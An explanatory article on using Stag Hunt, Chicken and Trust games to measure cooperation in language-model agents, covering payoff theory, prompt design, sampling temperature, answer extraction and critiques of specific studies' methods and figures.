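# Stag Hunt, Chicken and Trust games as tests of cooperation and reciprocity in language-model agents

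## The three games and why they are used to test language models

The Stag Hunt, Chicken and the Trust game are two-player games from game theory and experimental economics. In the Stag Hunt, the players do best if both cooperate, but a player who cooperates alone does worst. In Chicken, each player wants to stand firm while the other gives way, and both do worst if neither gives way. In the Trust game, one player sends money to another, the experimenter multiplies it, and the second player decides how much to send back. Experimenters have long run such games with people to study cooperation, caution, trust and reciprocity. In the early 2020s, researchers began to run them with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The researchers describe the game in writing, ask the model for a move and record its answer.

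A fourth game, the Prisoner's Dilemma, is useful background for the other three because it is the most heavily studied game in the field and the easiest way to learn the vocabulary.

### Payoff tables, dominance and equilibrium

Game theory models situations in which each party cares what the others do. *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology* (O'Connor, 2019) describes a game as having players, strategies (the actions open to them) and payoffs (what each player gets for every combination of actions). Strictly speaking, a payoff measures utility, which is how much the player values the outcome for whatever reason. Experiments use money or points as payoffs, which may not match utility, and much of the argument about these games concerns this difference.

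In the Prisoner's Dilemma, police question two suspects separately. Each can cooperate with the other by staying silent or defect by informing on them. O'Connor gives the payoffs below, with the row player's number first.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the partner cooperates, defecting gives a payoff of 3 and cooperating gives 2. If the partner defects, defecting gives 1 and cooperating gives 0. Defecting is better either way, so it *dominates* cooperating, and a player who only wants a high payoff doesn't need to guess what the partner will do. Two such players both defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 2 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, meaning a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own.

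Many games have no dominant action, and some have no equilibrium in definite actions. In rock-paper-scissors, whatever the two players show, at least one of them would rather have shown something else. The game does have an equilibrium in *mixed strategies*, where each player picks among the actions at random with fixed probabilities (a third each, in this case). If mixed strategies are allowed, every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one Nash equilibrium, as Sasidevan and Sinha (2015) note in *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas*. But some games, including the Stag Hunt and Chicken, have several, and then it is far from obvious which one rational players will reach.

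### Four payoffs and their order

Researchers describe the payoffs of a symmetric two-action game with four letters, each giving one player's payoff. R is the reward when both cooperate, and P is the punishment when both defect. T is the temptation, the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, and S is the "sucker's payoff" for cooperating with a defector. The order of these four numbers by size determines which game it is. The examples in the next table come from *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017), a DeepMind paper on learning agents that predates language-model experiments.

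| Game | Order of payoffs | Example (R, S, T, P) | T − R | P − S | Equilibria in definite actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | T > R > P > S | 3, 0, 4, 1 | 1 | 1 | both defect |
| Stag Hunt | R > T ≥ P > S | 4, 0, 3, 1 | −1 | 1 | both cooperate, or both defect |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | 3, 1, 4, 0 | 1 | −1 | one cooperates and the other defects (either way round) |

The two columns of differences correspond to two reasons a player might defect. Leibo and colleagues call the first *greed*, which is present when T is above R, so that defecting on a cooperator yields more than cooperating. The second is *fear*, which is present when P is above S, so that a player who expects the other to defect does better by defecting too. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both. The Stag Hunt has only fear, because a player can't gain by defecting on a cooperator. Chicken has only greed, because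 a player facing a defector does better by cooperating. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) treats the two differences as quantities, which is useful because two payoff tables can have the same ordering but differ greatly in how much a player stands to lose.

Leibo and colleagues count a game as a social dilemma if it has greed or fear and meets three conditions. Mutual cooperation must be better for a player than mutual defection (R > P), being exploited (R > S), and an even chance of exploiting or being exploited (2R > T + S).

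Only the order of the payoffs determines the type of game, so an experimenter can fix R and P and change the game by varying S and T. With R = 10 and P = 5, setting T = 8 and S = 2 gives a Stag Hunt, where the only motive to defect is fear. Raising T to 12 adds greed and makes the game a Prisoner's Dilemma. Raising S to 7 as well removes the fear, which gives Chicken. Returning T to 8 while keeping S at 7 removes the greed too, which gives Harmony, a game in which cooperation is the dominant strategy.

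*Humans display a reduced set of consistent behavioral phenotypes in dyadic games* (Poncela-Casasnovas, Gutiérrez-Roig and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment that covered this whole grid with 541 visitors to a fair in Barcelona. T ranged from 5 to 15 and S from 0 to 10. The two moves were shown as colours to avoid loaded words, and players exchanged their points for lottery tickets. People cooperated 29% of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 40% in Chicken (which the paper calls Snowdrift), 46% in the Stag Hunt and 80% in Harmony. Averaging over the symmetric equilibria would give 0%, 50%, 50% and 100% respectively.

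Individuals' behavior across games is more telling than the averages. A clustering algorithm sorted the players into five groups. "Optimists" (20%) cooperated whenever R was above T, so they reacted to greed and ignored fear. "Pessimists" (21%) cooperated whenever S was above P, so they reacted to fear and ignored greed. The "Envious" (30%) cooperated only where they could not end up behind their partner, the "Trustful" (17%) cooperated nearly everywhere, and the remaining 12% looked random. The first three groups all defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so a researcher who ran only that game would have grouped 71% of these people together and missed that they were following three different rules. This seems to be the best argument for using several games on any kind of subject, including language models.

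[Correction: the last sentence above is garbled. It should read: "That is a strong argument for using several games on any kind of subject, language models included."]

In one corner of the grid, a high rate of "cooperation" is not the best joint result. With T = 15 and S = 9, two Chicken players who take turns insisting average 12 points each, more than the 10 they each get if both yield every time. These payoffs break the third of Leibo and colleagues' conditions.

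### What each game adds to the Prisoner's Dilemma

**The Stag Hunt** also tests whether a player believes its partner will cooperate. The story comes from Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*, where a man hunting deer with others abandons his post because a hare runs past. In *The Stag Hunt*, Skyrms (2001) took the story as a prototype of the social contract. To make it a game, Skyrms assumed that each hunter chooses either deer or hare, that nobody catches a deer alone, that a deer is worth much more, and that the chance of catching a hare does not depend on what others do. Under the last assumption, choosing hare is worth the same whatever the partner does, so T equals P. Other versions let T exceed P, so the ordering has "≥" in the middle.

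Each player's best reply is to match the partner's choice of stag or hare. A purely selfish player therefore has to estimate what the partner will do. Stag has the higher expected payoff only if the probability that the partner hunts stag is above a value called the stag threshold. *Escaping the State of Nature* (Long, 2019) also calls the game the Assurance Game and illustrates it with Hume's example of two neighbours who can agree to drain a shared meadow because each sees that the project fails without him.

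**Chicken** adds the problem of yielding under threat. Russell's *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare* (1959) compares nuclear brinkmanship to a sport in which two drivers race towards each other along a white line and the first to swerve loses face. Political scientists still use the comparison. *We haven't got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2023) models the Cuban missile crisis as a game of Chicken that unfolds over time. Biologists call a game with the same payoffs Hawk-Dove. It is also known as Snowdrift, after a milder story in which two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift and each hopes the other will shovel.

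Here the best reply is the opposite of the partner's move, so two identical players cannot both follow the same definite rule and be in equilibrium. They can, however, both randomise. If the partner cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns pR + (1 − p)S on average and defecting earns pT + (1 − p)P. Setting the two equal gives the formula in Sasidevan and Sinha:

p* = (P − S) / (R + P − T − S)

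With the Chicken payoffs in the table above, p* is (0 − 1) / (3 + 0 − 4 − 1), or one half. Each player then averages 2 points, compared with 3 if both always yielded, and a quarter of encounters end in a crash.

**The Trust game** adds a test of whether a player repays someone who took a risk on them. It is sequential, so the second player sees the first player's move before responding. Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995) introduced it as an "investment game" in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*. According to EconPort's page on the paper, both players started with $10, the first chose how much to pass to an anonymous second player, the experimenters tripled that amount, and the second chose how much to return. Each pair played once, and nobody could learn who had done what, so neither reputation nor punishment could explain a generous choice.

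The selfish prediction comes from reasoning backwards. A trustee, who moves second, will keep everything if they care only about money, so a selfish trustor who foresees this sends nothing. Yet 30 of the 32 trustors sent something. The trustor faces the same fear as a player in the Stag Hunt. The trustee faces only the temptation to keep the money, because the trustor has already moved.

### How a language model makes a move

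A language model is a neural network trained on a large amount of text. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a word or piece of a word. Software draws one token using these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The experimenter supplies the starting text, or *prompt*, which gives the rules, the payoffs, the names of the moves and perhaps the results of earlier rounds. A language-model agent is the model together with the software that builds its prompts, stores any history and carries out its answers, though this software does very little in a single-round game.

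Drawing the token is called *sampling*, and a setting called *temperature* controls how random it is. The software raises each probability to the power of one over the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose a model must answer with one of two labels and gives "stag" a probability of 70% at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 that probability rises to about 84%, and near zero the model picks stag every time. The same model can therefore have a cooperation rate of 70%, 84% or 100% on the same prompt, depending on the temperature the experimenter chose. A spread of answers is also weak evidence of a mixed strategy, because sampling produces a spread whether or not randomising makes sense in the game.

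Many models write out *reasoning text* before they answer, either because the prompt requests it or because their developers trained them to. Each token of that text becomes part of the input for later tokens, so the text can change the model's move. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) tested three small open models on the Barcelona grid. Llama-3.1-8B cooperated almost at random when it had to reply with only a label, but its choices followed a clear pattern across the grid when the prompt led it through steps of reasoning.

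### Two reasons for running the experiments

Some researchers want to know how deployed agents will treat each other and the people they deal with. If companies let models negotiate, schedule or buy on their behalf, it matters whether those models give way to a threat or exploit a partner who has moved first. Other researchers want to use models in place of human subjects, which would make experiments cheaper and let them try out designs before recruiting anyone. Cera Palatsi and colleagues are interested in both uses. They favour classical games because these have known solutions, plenty of human data and rules that are easy to put into words.

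The two aims lead to different judgements of the same result. In the final set-up, Llama's cooperation rates across the grid correlated with the human ones at 0.89, while Qwen2.5-7B's correlated with the Nash equilibrium at 0.93. As a substitute for Barcelona fairgoers, Llama did well and Qwen failed. But someone about to deploy Qwen would treat its closeness to equilibrium play as a finding about the product, and perhaps a welcome one. Neither figure carries over to other models, and both models were small for their time.

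When language models stand in for human participants, repeated runs of one model are more like one person answering many times than like a varied crowd. Cera Palatsi and colleagues describe earlier work by Horton in which GPT-3's text-davinci-003, an early model, kept choosing whatever maximised the total payoff. Matching human choices required an artificial population in which 52% of the agents were told to be selfish, 32% to favour efficiency and 15% to dislike inequality.

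Using these games to predict how deployed agents will behave raises another problem, which Leibo and colleagues described before language models were tested this way. A payoff table treats cooperation as a single act, but real dilemmas unfold over time, allow degrees of cooperation and give each side only partial information. The researchers trained agents in two simulated worlds, one about gathering apples and one about hunting in a pack. Both reduced to the payoff table of a Prisoner's Dilemma, yet the same change to the environment could encourage cooperation in one and discourage it in the other. A model's move in a one-line game may therefore be a poor guide to how it would behave over a week of bargaining.

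### Social preferences and behavioural tendencies

A *social preference* is a stable concern for other players' payoffs or intentions that guides choices beyond one's own gain. Economists include this concern in the player's utility function, which in the simplest version is the player's own payoff plus w times the partner's. In O'Connor's Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating with a cooperator is then worth 2 + 2w, and defecting is worth 3. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 3w, and defecting is worth 1 + w. Cooperating is better in both cases when w is above one half, so a game that is a Prisoner's Dilemma in money becomes a Harmony game in utility.

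A *behavioural tendency* is only a regularity in what a player does, such as a model cooperating in 70% of runs with a given prompt and settings. Many different causes can produce it. O'Connor makes this point about evolutionary models, which can explain altruistic behaviour without showing which psychological trait produces it. In the Stag Hunt, a player with w = 0 hunts stag if it expects the other player to do the same. In Chicken, the same player yields to an opponent who seems certain not to yield. Cooperation in either game is therefore compatible with complete selfishness, and, as Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues point out, differences between players may come from their predictions about others. Returning money in a single anonymous Trust game is harder to explain this way, because the player gains nothing by it. But *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (Ashraf et al., 2006) lists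 internalised norms as well as social preferences as a possible cause, and a language model may also be reproducing what its training text says people do.

The tendency may be enough to predict an agent's choices under fixed conditions. A researcher who calls it a preference also claims that the same concern will shape choices when the payoffs, the wording or the partner change. Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues suggest testing this by having the same subject play many games. A common logic across the games would support the idea of stable values, while choices that only follow each game's incentives would count against it.

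## Turning a game into a prompt and an answer into a data point

To turn a payoff table into an experiment, a researcher has to put the game into words, describe any earlier rounds, ask for a move, find the move in the model's reply, and calculate a rate from many such moves. Game theory doesn't specify how to do any of this, and some of these decisions change the result a great deal.

### Writing the prompt

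*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4, Claude 2 and three other models, all now old, using a prompt with three parts: the rules, the history of play and the question. After each round, the software adds both players' moves and points to the history and sends the whole text again. The model has no other record of the match, so anything that looks like learning or holding a grudge has to come from that text.

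Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, used the same three blocks for 38 games. One was a Stag Hunt with R = 4, S = 0, T = 3 and P = 2. With the neutral option letters J and F, and one round already over, a prompt for it could look like this:

> You and one other player will play the same game for 10 rounds. In every round, each of you picks Option J or Option F without seeing the other's pick.
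>
> If you pick J and the other player picks J, you get 4 points and they get 4 points.
> If you pick J and the other player picks F, you get 0 points and they get 3 points.
> If you pick F and the other player picks J, you get 3 points and they get 0 points.
> If you pick F and the other player picks F, you get 2 points and they get 2 points.
>
> In round 1, you picked J and the other player picked F. You got 0 points and they got 3 points.
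>
> This is round 2 of 10. Which do you pick, Option J or Option F? Reply with the letter only.

In the prompt, the letters J and F replace the words "stag" and "hare". Researchers also avoid "cooperate" and "defect", because the models' training text contains plenty of game theory. When Cera Palatsi and colleagues used terms like "opponent" and "cooperate" in early prompts, the models seemed to recall textbook scenarios instead of working through the payoffs.

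A model that picks J here may be choosing stag, but it may also favour the letter J or whichever option comes first. To cancel out those two habits, the researcher also runs a counterbalanced twin, in which stag moves from J to F and from first place to second:

> You and one other player will play the same game for 10 rounds. In every round, each of you picks Option J or Option F without seeing the other's pick.
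>
> If you pick J and the other player picks J, you get 2 points and they get 2 points.
> If you pick J and the other player picks F, you get 3 points and they get 0 points.
> If you pick F and the other player picks J, you get 0 points and they get 3 points.
> If you pick F and the other player picks F, you get 4 points and they get 4 points.
>
> Round 1: you picked F and the other player picked J. You got 0 points and they got 3 points.
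>
> This is round 2 of 10. Which do you pick, Option J or Option F? Reply with the letter only.

A model that always answers J picks stag in the first version and hare in the twin, and so does a model that always takes the first option. Either habit averages out to 50% stag, whereas the first prompt alone would have shown 100%. Telling the two habits apart requires the other two combinations of letter and position. If the researcher carelessly listed F first as well when reassigning the letters, stag would come first in both versions, and a habit of taking the first option would look like steady cooperation.

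Akata and colleagues found that several small open models, including the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, chose the first option more than 95% of the time, whatever it was, and left them out of the main experiments. For the remaining models, they varied the order of the options, the letters and the unit of payment. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-4 almost never returned to mutual cooperation with a partner that had defected once, except in two versions that paid in coins.

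Replacing the payoffs 4, 0, 3 and 2 with 3, 1, 4 and 0 is enough to turn either prompt into a game of Chicken, in which the stag option becomes yielding. The Trust game needs two different prompts, one asking the trustor how much to send and one telling the trustee how much arrived and asking how much to return. Because the answers are amounts, the software also has to check that each amount is allowed. In Affonso's version, the trustor can send up to 10 tokens, and the trustee can return up to three times what the trustor sent.

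### Choices the payoff table leaves open

Three studies that all put payoffs into sentences still differ in nearly everything else.

| | Akata and colleagues | Cera Palatsi and colleagues | Affonso |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 10 rounds, end announced | 1 round | usually 10 rounds, end announced |
| Partner | other models, scripts, people | an anonymous player | other models and scripts, or scripts only |
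| Option labels | J and F, other pairs as a check | A and B, in random roles | one of six letter pairs |
| Temperature | 0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Form of answer | one token | long reasoning | free text |

A prompt can present the payoffs in sentences or in a matrix. A matrix is compact, but the model has to work out which number in each cell is its own payoff, so a wrong move may be a reading error. Affonso chose sentences to reduce effects of the format.

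Repeating a game lets the researcher see how a model reacts to its partner, but it also gives a selfish player a reason to cooperate. Models may cooperate for the same reason even in a one-round game. Cera Palatsi and colleagues had to stress that there was only one round and that both players moved at once, because the models tended to cooperate to try to influence later rounds or the other player's current move.

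In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a known last round, a selfish player defects in that round and, reasoning backwards, has no reason to cooperate in any earlier one. In theory, a known last round doesn't rule out cooperation in the Stag Hunt, because stag is the best reply to stag even in that round. Telling a model that the game lasts 10 rounds is therefore a much bigger intervention in the Prisoner's Dilemma than in the Stag Hunt.

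A model can play against a script or a live partner. A scripted partner follows the same rule against every model, which makes models easier to compare. Tit-for-tat, for example, cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. A live partner is closer to what a deployed agent would meet, but each model's cooperation rate then depends partly on whom it played.

Temperature controls the spread of a model's answers, and it also matters when the model plays a copy of itself. At temperature 0, two copies with identical prompts should make identical moves. In the Stag Hunt they match automatically, which makes them look well coordinated. In Chicken they either both yield or both crash. Neither result is much evidence of how the model would treat a different opponent.

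The researcher can collect many moves and count them, or ask the model for the probability with which it would choose each option. The stated probabilities are a good test of whether the model can work out the equilibrium but a poor guide to how it will play, since a model can answer "50%" in Chicken and then make the same move every time at temperature 0.

The **system prompt** is text placed before the request, usually to give the model a role. Cera Palatsi and colleagues used the stock line "You are a helpful assistant", and Affonso used none. The word "helpful" might make a model more likely to give way.

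### What the instructions assume

A game's rules and payoffs define the possible outcomes, but not what a player should want. In human experiments, money provides some of the motivation. A model isn't paid and its points are only numbers in a text, so researchers often add a sentence to the prompt stating a goal. The wording of that sentence can determine what the game is able to measure.

One approach is to ask the model to play a person. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, opened their questionnaires by asking the model to act like a participant in the survey. This is sensible if the aim is to simulate participants, but the answer is the model's imitation of a participant and may differ from what the same model would do as somebody's purchasing agent.

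A prompt that tells the model to act as a human *and* to maximise its earnings gives it conflicting instructions. In the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who maximises earnings never cooperates, while the Barcelona fairgoers cooperated 29% of the time. If one model always defects and another cooperates 29% of the time, each has followed one of the instructions, and the researcher can't tell whether the difference reflects their dispositions or which instruction they gave more weight.

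A prompt that makes the model's own score its sole objective sets w, the weight on the partner's payoff in the earlier utility function, to zero. Cooperating in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma or returning money in a one-round Trust game then becomes an error or a failure to follow instructions, so the wording is nearly useless for studying social preferences. It is much more useful for studying beliefs in the Stag Hunt and Chicken. A selfish player's best move in those games depends on what the partner will do, so an obedient model's choice reveals something about its expectations.

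The instructions of Cera Palatsi and colleagues are milder, but they still discourage the model from trying to outscore the other player, which seems to have been a common motive among the people whose behavior it was supposed to reproduce. The prompt states that each player's prize depends only on that player's own points and that the difference in points has no effect. The researchers added this because the models kept trying to beat the other player, even in Harmony games, where doing so hurt both. Yet 30% of the Barcelona players, the "Envious" group, followed a rule based on that difference.

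Leaving out the goal avoids these problems, but the model then has to infer what the points are for. Omitting the goal is probably still the best way to measure a default tendency, as long as the researcher also checks whether the tendency persists when the goal is explicit. Akata and colleagues ran such a check for GPT-4.

### Reading the answer and computing a score

Akata and colleagues compared the probabilities the model gave to the two option letters as the next token and recorded the more likely letter as its move. This always yields a move, even if the model would otherwise have written something else. Affonso's software searched the reply for an option letter and dropped the trial if it found none, which happened less than 1% of the time. Dropping so few trials is harmless, but if a model often refused to choose, and did so mainly in the games where cooperating is risky, the remaining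 answers would misrepresent its behavior.

Long answers are harder to parse, because a model may mention both letters several times before choosing one. Cera Palatsi and colleagues used a second language model to extract the final choice. To select that model, they labelled 100 long answers by hand and compared three candidates with those labels. Qwen2.5-7B was right 97% of the time, Llama-3.1-8B 96% and Mistral-7B 83%. If every error flipped the move, Mistral's error rate would turn a true cooperation rate of 90% into a measured one of about 76%.

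The software then turns the moves into a score. The cooperation rate is the share of moves that are cooperative. In repeated games, researchers also compute conditional cooperation rates, one for moves that follow a partner's cooperation and one for moves that follow a defection. Other scores describe the pair of players, and these can be misleading in the Stag Hunt.

Zhou and colleagues had copies of one model play the Stag Hunt together and scored them on efficiency, which places their joint payoff on a scale between the lowest and highest possible. In the prompt above, two stag hunters get 8 points in total, two hare hunters get 4, and a mismatched pair gets 3, so their efficiency scores are 1, 0.2 and 0, respectively. Their cooperation rates are 100%, 0% and 50%. The mismatched pair is more cooperative than the two hare hunters but less efficient, so a ranking of models could depend on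 which score the researcher picked.

Affonso's coordination score is the share of rounds in which the two players choose the same action. Two players who both hunt hare for ten rounds get the same perfect score as two who both hunt stag. So although he found that the 25 models differ little in coordination, they could still differ greatly in how often they hunt stag.

### Four ways to extract an answer from the same model

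The November 2025 study by Cera Palatsi and colleagues is the best evidence of how much these choices matter, because the researchers changed the extraction method while keeping the games fixed. They used the Barcelona grid, whose 121 games all have R = 10 and P = 5. The human baseline also came from one-round games. The fairgoers played on tablets against random partners and chose without seeing the other player's move. They cooperated 48% of the time, averaged over the grid.

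Each model played each game 20 times. The researchers had first tried the original instructions for human players, found that the models gave chatty answers and ignored the payoffs, and rewrote the text until the answers seemed plausible. They then compared four methods, each adding a step to the one before.

| Method | What it adds | Llama-3.1-8B's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | the model replies with a label only | almost random |
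| Double | the model writes a long answer, and Qwen picks out the label | more cooperation in Harmony |
| Multi-step | the prompt guides the model through the four outcomes | high cooperation where S ≥ T, low where T > R |
| Logical verifier | Qwen first throws out answers it classes as illogical | close to the human pattern |

The correlation of 0.89 between Llama and the fairgoers comes from the last row. It is less impressive beside the paper's other figures. Qwen played close to the Nash equilibrium and still correlated with the human data at 0.79. Correlation also ignores differences in overall level, and Llama cooperated 40% of the time, compared with 48% for the humans. The mean squared difference between the two was 0.031, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 18 percentage points per game.

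The "Nash equilibrium" in this comparison also depends on a choice, because a Stag Hunt has two equilibria in which neither player randomizes. The researchers picked one by simulating a population that starts with half cooperators and in which the action that earns more becomes more common. With these payoffs, everyone ends up hunting stag if T is below 5 + S, and hare if T is above it. At S = 2, for example, the simulation predicts full cooperation when T is 6 and none when T is 8. Starting with a different share of cooperators would change this threshold.

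There is a good case that the last two steps uncovered Llama's behavior rather than selecting it. A small model that must answer with a single label has no room to compare eight numbers, so its near-random moves may only show that it had not processed the game. The researchers added the verifier to remove answers with bad arithmetic or with a final choice that contradicted the reasoning, much as a human experimenter drops participants who fail an attention check. The three models also behaved differently under the same procedure. Mistral cooperated mainly when R was at least T, like the Barcelona "Optimists", and Qwen stayed near equilibrium. If the procedure simply manufactured human-looking results, it should have done so for Mistral and Qwen too.

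However, the researchers tuned both steps on cooperation itself. They tried several versions of the multi-step prompt and kept the one that produced the most cooperation from Llama and Mistral in games where S ≥ T. They chose the verifier's prompt the same way. They reasoned that cooperating is the only sensible choice in those games, so a model that defects there has misunderstood something. That is fair, but this region also stands out most in the human data, because people cooperated a lot there and at lower, fairly even rates elsewhere. Only 21 of the 121 games are in the region, but a model that gets this contrast right will already correlate well with the human data. The tuning therefore pushed the models towards the human pattern, even though the researchers didn't fit them to the human data directly.

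The verifier's instructions are suspicious in another way, because their three examples of good answers come very close to the pattern Llama ended up with. Two cooperate in Harmony games where S ≥ T, and the third defects in a Prisoner's Dilemma because defecting guarantees 5 points and might bring 15. The instructions also give three examples of bad answers, but none of the six examples is a Stag Hunt. The verifier also had to judge whether an answer made sense, and it was Qwen, the model that played closest to equilibrium. An answer that cooperated out of concern for the other player could pass this test, but the final rates don't show how often one did.

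The filter was also applied unevenly. Qwen repeatedly rejected answers in some games, so the software switched the verifier off for those games to avoid an endless loop. Up to 25% of a game's answers were accepted without verification, mostly in games where S and T were both high, which is the Chicken corner of the Barcelona grid.

The most likely explanation is a mixture of the two, in which guided reasoning let Llama use the payoffs and the tuning then sharpened the contrast that matters most for the correlation. Comparing the answers the verifier rejected with those it accepted would help check this. If cooperation was equally common in both groups for each game, the filter only removed noise. A stronger test is to predict human choices before anyone has collected them. Cera Palatsi and colleagues extended the grid to 441 games, recorded Llama's choices in the 320 new ones and preregistered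 an experiment to compare them with people's.

How much the filtering matters depends on what the results are for. A filter is legitimate for simulating human participants if the predictions made with it hold up on new games. But the filtered figure is the wrong one for predicting what an agent will do, unless the agent will run behind the same filter, because a company that deploys Llama without it also gets the illogical answers.

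### A much larger study with thin coverage of frontier models

Affonso's single-author preprint from April 2026 covers newer and stronger models. It tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, including two versions each of the Stag Hunt and Chicken, a standard Trust game and a repeated one. Every model ran at temperature 1.0. The software drew one of six letter pairs for each trial (one complete match) and shuffled the order of the options each round.

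The study combines two designs. In Design F, 16 mostly cheaper models played each other, copies of themselves and scripted partners, with five trials for each combination of model, partner and game. In Design G, nine frontier models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, played only scripted partners, with one trial per combination. Design G was smaller because its models cost more to run. A trial with Opus 4.6 cost about 15 cents, compared with half a cent for the cheapest models.

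One trial per combination is a very small sample. The Stag Hunt had three scripted partners and Chicken had four, so a frontier model played each partner once in each version of the game. At temperature 1.0, a single unusual first move can change the course of all ten rounds. Averages over many games are more stable but give less information about any particular game.

The two designs also make it hard to compare cheap and frontier models. The models in Design F faced a different set of partners from those in Design G, and a model that reciprocates will cooperate more with cooperative partners. The paper's headline comparison, 1.5% cooperation for GPT-5 Nano and 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, is between a model from Design F and one from Design G. The gap is so large that the partners probably don't explain all of it, but "48-fold" is too precise for this design. These cooperation rates also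 exclude the Stag Hunt, Chicken and the Trust game, and come from ten other games, mainly versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and public goods games.

The paper also reports inconsistent trial counts. It gives a total of 51,906 trials but reports 54,560 for Design F alone. The counts listed for each model add up to 47,969 for Design F and 3,937 for Design G, which together match the total. The 54,560 figure is probably the planned size of Design F. If so, about 12% of its planned trials are missing, and it matters whether they are missing at random or mostly from certain models and games.

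A smaller inconsistency concerns the option letters. According to the main text, each trial uses one letter pair, and only the order of presentation is shuffled. But a passage in the supplement suggests that "cooperate" could move from J to F between rounds. If that happened and the software didn't rewrite the history to match, the model's prompt would have contained a misleading record of its partner's moves, a serious problem for any measure of reciprocity. Other researchers can check this in the public data and code.

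Affonso also registered versions of the experiment with different cover stories, goals and personalities but did not run them at scale. Shuffling the letters and their order helps control for a model's preference for a particular letter or position, but it doesn't show whether a model that cooperates when its options are labelled J and F would also cooperate when the choice is about an invoice.

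## Stag Hunt: belief in a partner and aversion to risk

A selfish player will hunt stag only if the partner seems likely enough to do the same, and the payoffs determine how likely that must be. In the experiments below, the required probability ranges from 20% to about 94%, so choosing hare can be sensible in one experiment and puzzling in another.

### The stag threshold

Suppose the partner hunts stag with probability p. Comparing the average payoffs of the two actions, as for Chicken, shows that stag is the better choice when

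p(R − T) > (1 − p)(P − S)

R − T is what a player gains by joining a partner who hunts stag, and P − S is what a player loses by hunting stag alone. Solving for p gives the stag threshold:

p* = (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

As in Chicken, the players are in equilibrium if both randomise with this probability, but in Stag Hunt the equilibrium is fragile. A player who becomes even slightly more confident that the other will hunt stag should always hunt stag.

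| R, S, T, P | R − T | P − S | Stag threshold | Best choice against a 50–50 partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 3, 2 | 1 | 2 | 2/3 | hare |
| 5, 0, 4, 3 | 1 | 3 | 3/4 | hare |
| 5, 0, 3, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1/3 | stag |

With Affonso's payoffs (first row), a player who hunts stag instead of hare loses 2 points if the partner hunts hare and gains only 1 if the partner hunts stag. Hunting stag therefore has the higher expected payoff only if the partner is more than twice as likely to hunt stag as hare. *NetworkGames* (Qiu, 2025) used payoffs of 5, 0, 3 and 1, where the possible loss is half the possible gain.

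### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

Harsanyi and Selten (1988), in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*, proposed two criteria for choosing between equilibria such as joint stag and joint hare. An equilibrium is *payoff-dominant* if it gives every player a higher payoff than the other does, as joint stag always does. *Risk dominance* depends on how much a player loses by being the only one to leave an equilibrium. In a symmetric game with two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action is best against a partner who is equally likely to choose either action. Joint stag is therefore risk-dominant when the threshold is below one half, and joint hare when it is above.

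Harsanyi and Selten gave payoff dominance priority when the two criteria conflict, but some later theory favours risk dominance. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026) cites work showing that a population can settle on the risk-dominant equilibrium in the long run if players keep making occasional mistakes. The simulation that Cera Palatsi and colleagues used also reached the risk-dominant equilibrium, because half of its players cooperated at the start.

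With the payoffs 5, 0, 3, 1, the two criteria agree on stag. A player who wants the highest average score should choose hare only if the partner is less than 33% likely to hunt stag, so a player with no idea what the partner will do should hunt stag. With 5, 0, 4, 3, the player should choose hare if the partner is less than 75% likely to hunt stag. A 50% stag rate is therefore surprisingly low in the first game and fairly high in the second.

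### Why a player might choose hare

With Affonso's payoffs, a player who puts the partner's chance of hunting stag below 2/3 will choose hare, and a more optimistic player who dislikes risk might do the same. Economists usually represent risk aversion with a utility function that flattens out as payoffs grow, such as the square root. With that function, the payoffs 4, 0, 3 and 2 are worth 2, 0, 1.73 and 1.41, and the threshold rises to 1.41 / (0.27 + 1.41), or about 0.84. A player who is 75% sure the partner will hunt stag should therefore choose stag to maximize their average score, but hare to maximize their expected utility.

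Qiu's payoffs are even more sensitive to risk aversion. Square-root utility raises their threshold from 1/3 to about 0.66, which makes hare the better choice against a 50–50 partner. Choosing hare in that game is therefore still ambiguous, although only strong pessimism or considerable risk aversion would explain it.

The square root probably exaggerates the effect, because it is steepest near zero and a lone stag hunter gets zero in these games. If the player already has 10 points and counts them as wealth, the threshold for Affonso's payoffs is only 0.69. A running total in the prompt of a repeated game might affect a model similarly, if the model treats the total as wealth.

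Players may also hunt hare out of rivalry, since a lone stag hunter earns S while the partner earns T, which is higher. The "Envious" players in Barcelona, who cooperated only where they couldn't earn less than their partner, would therefore hunt hare even with a fairly reliable partner. Altruism can also change the threshold.

The simplest way to separate pessimism from risk aversion is to also ask the model how likely its partner is to hunt stag. If the model answers 80% and then chooses hare in Affonso's game, pessimism doesn't explain the choice. Stating a number may change the move, so in some runs the experimenter should ask only for the move.

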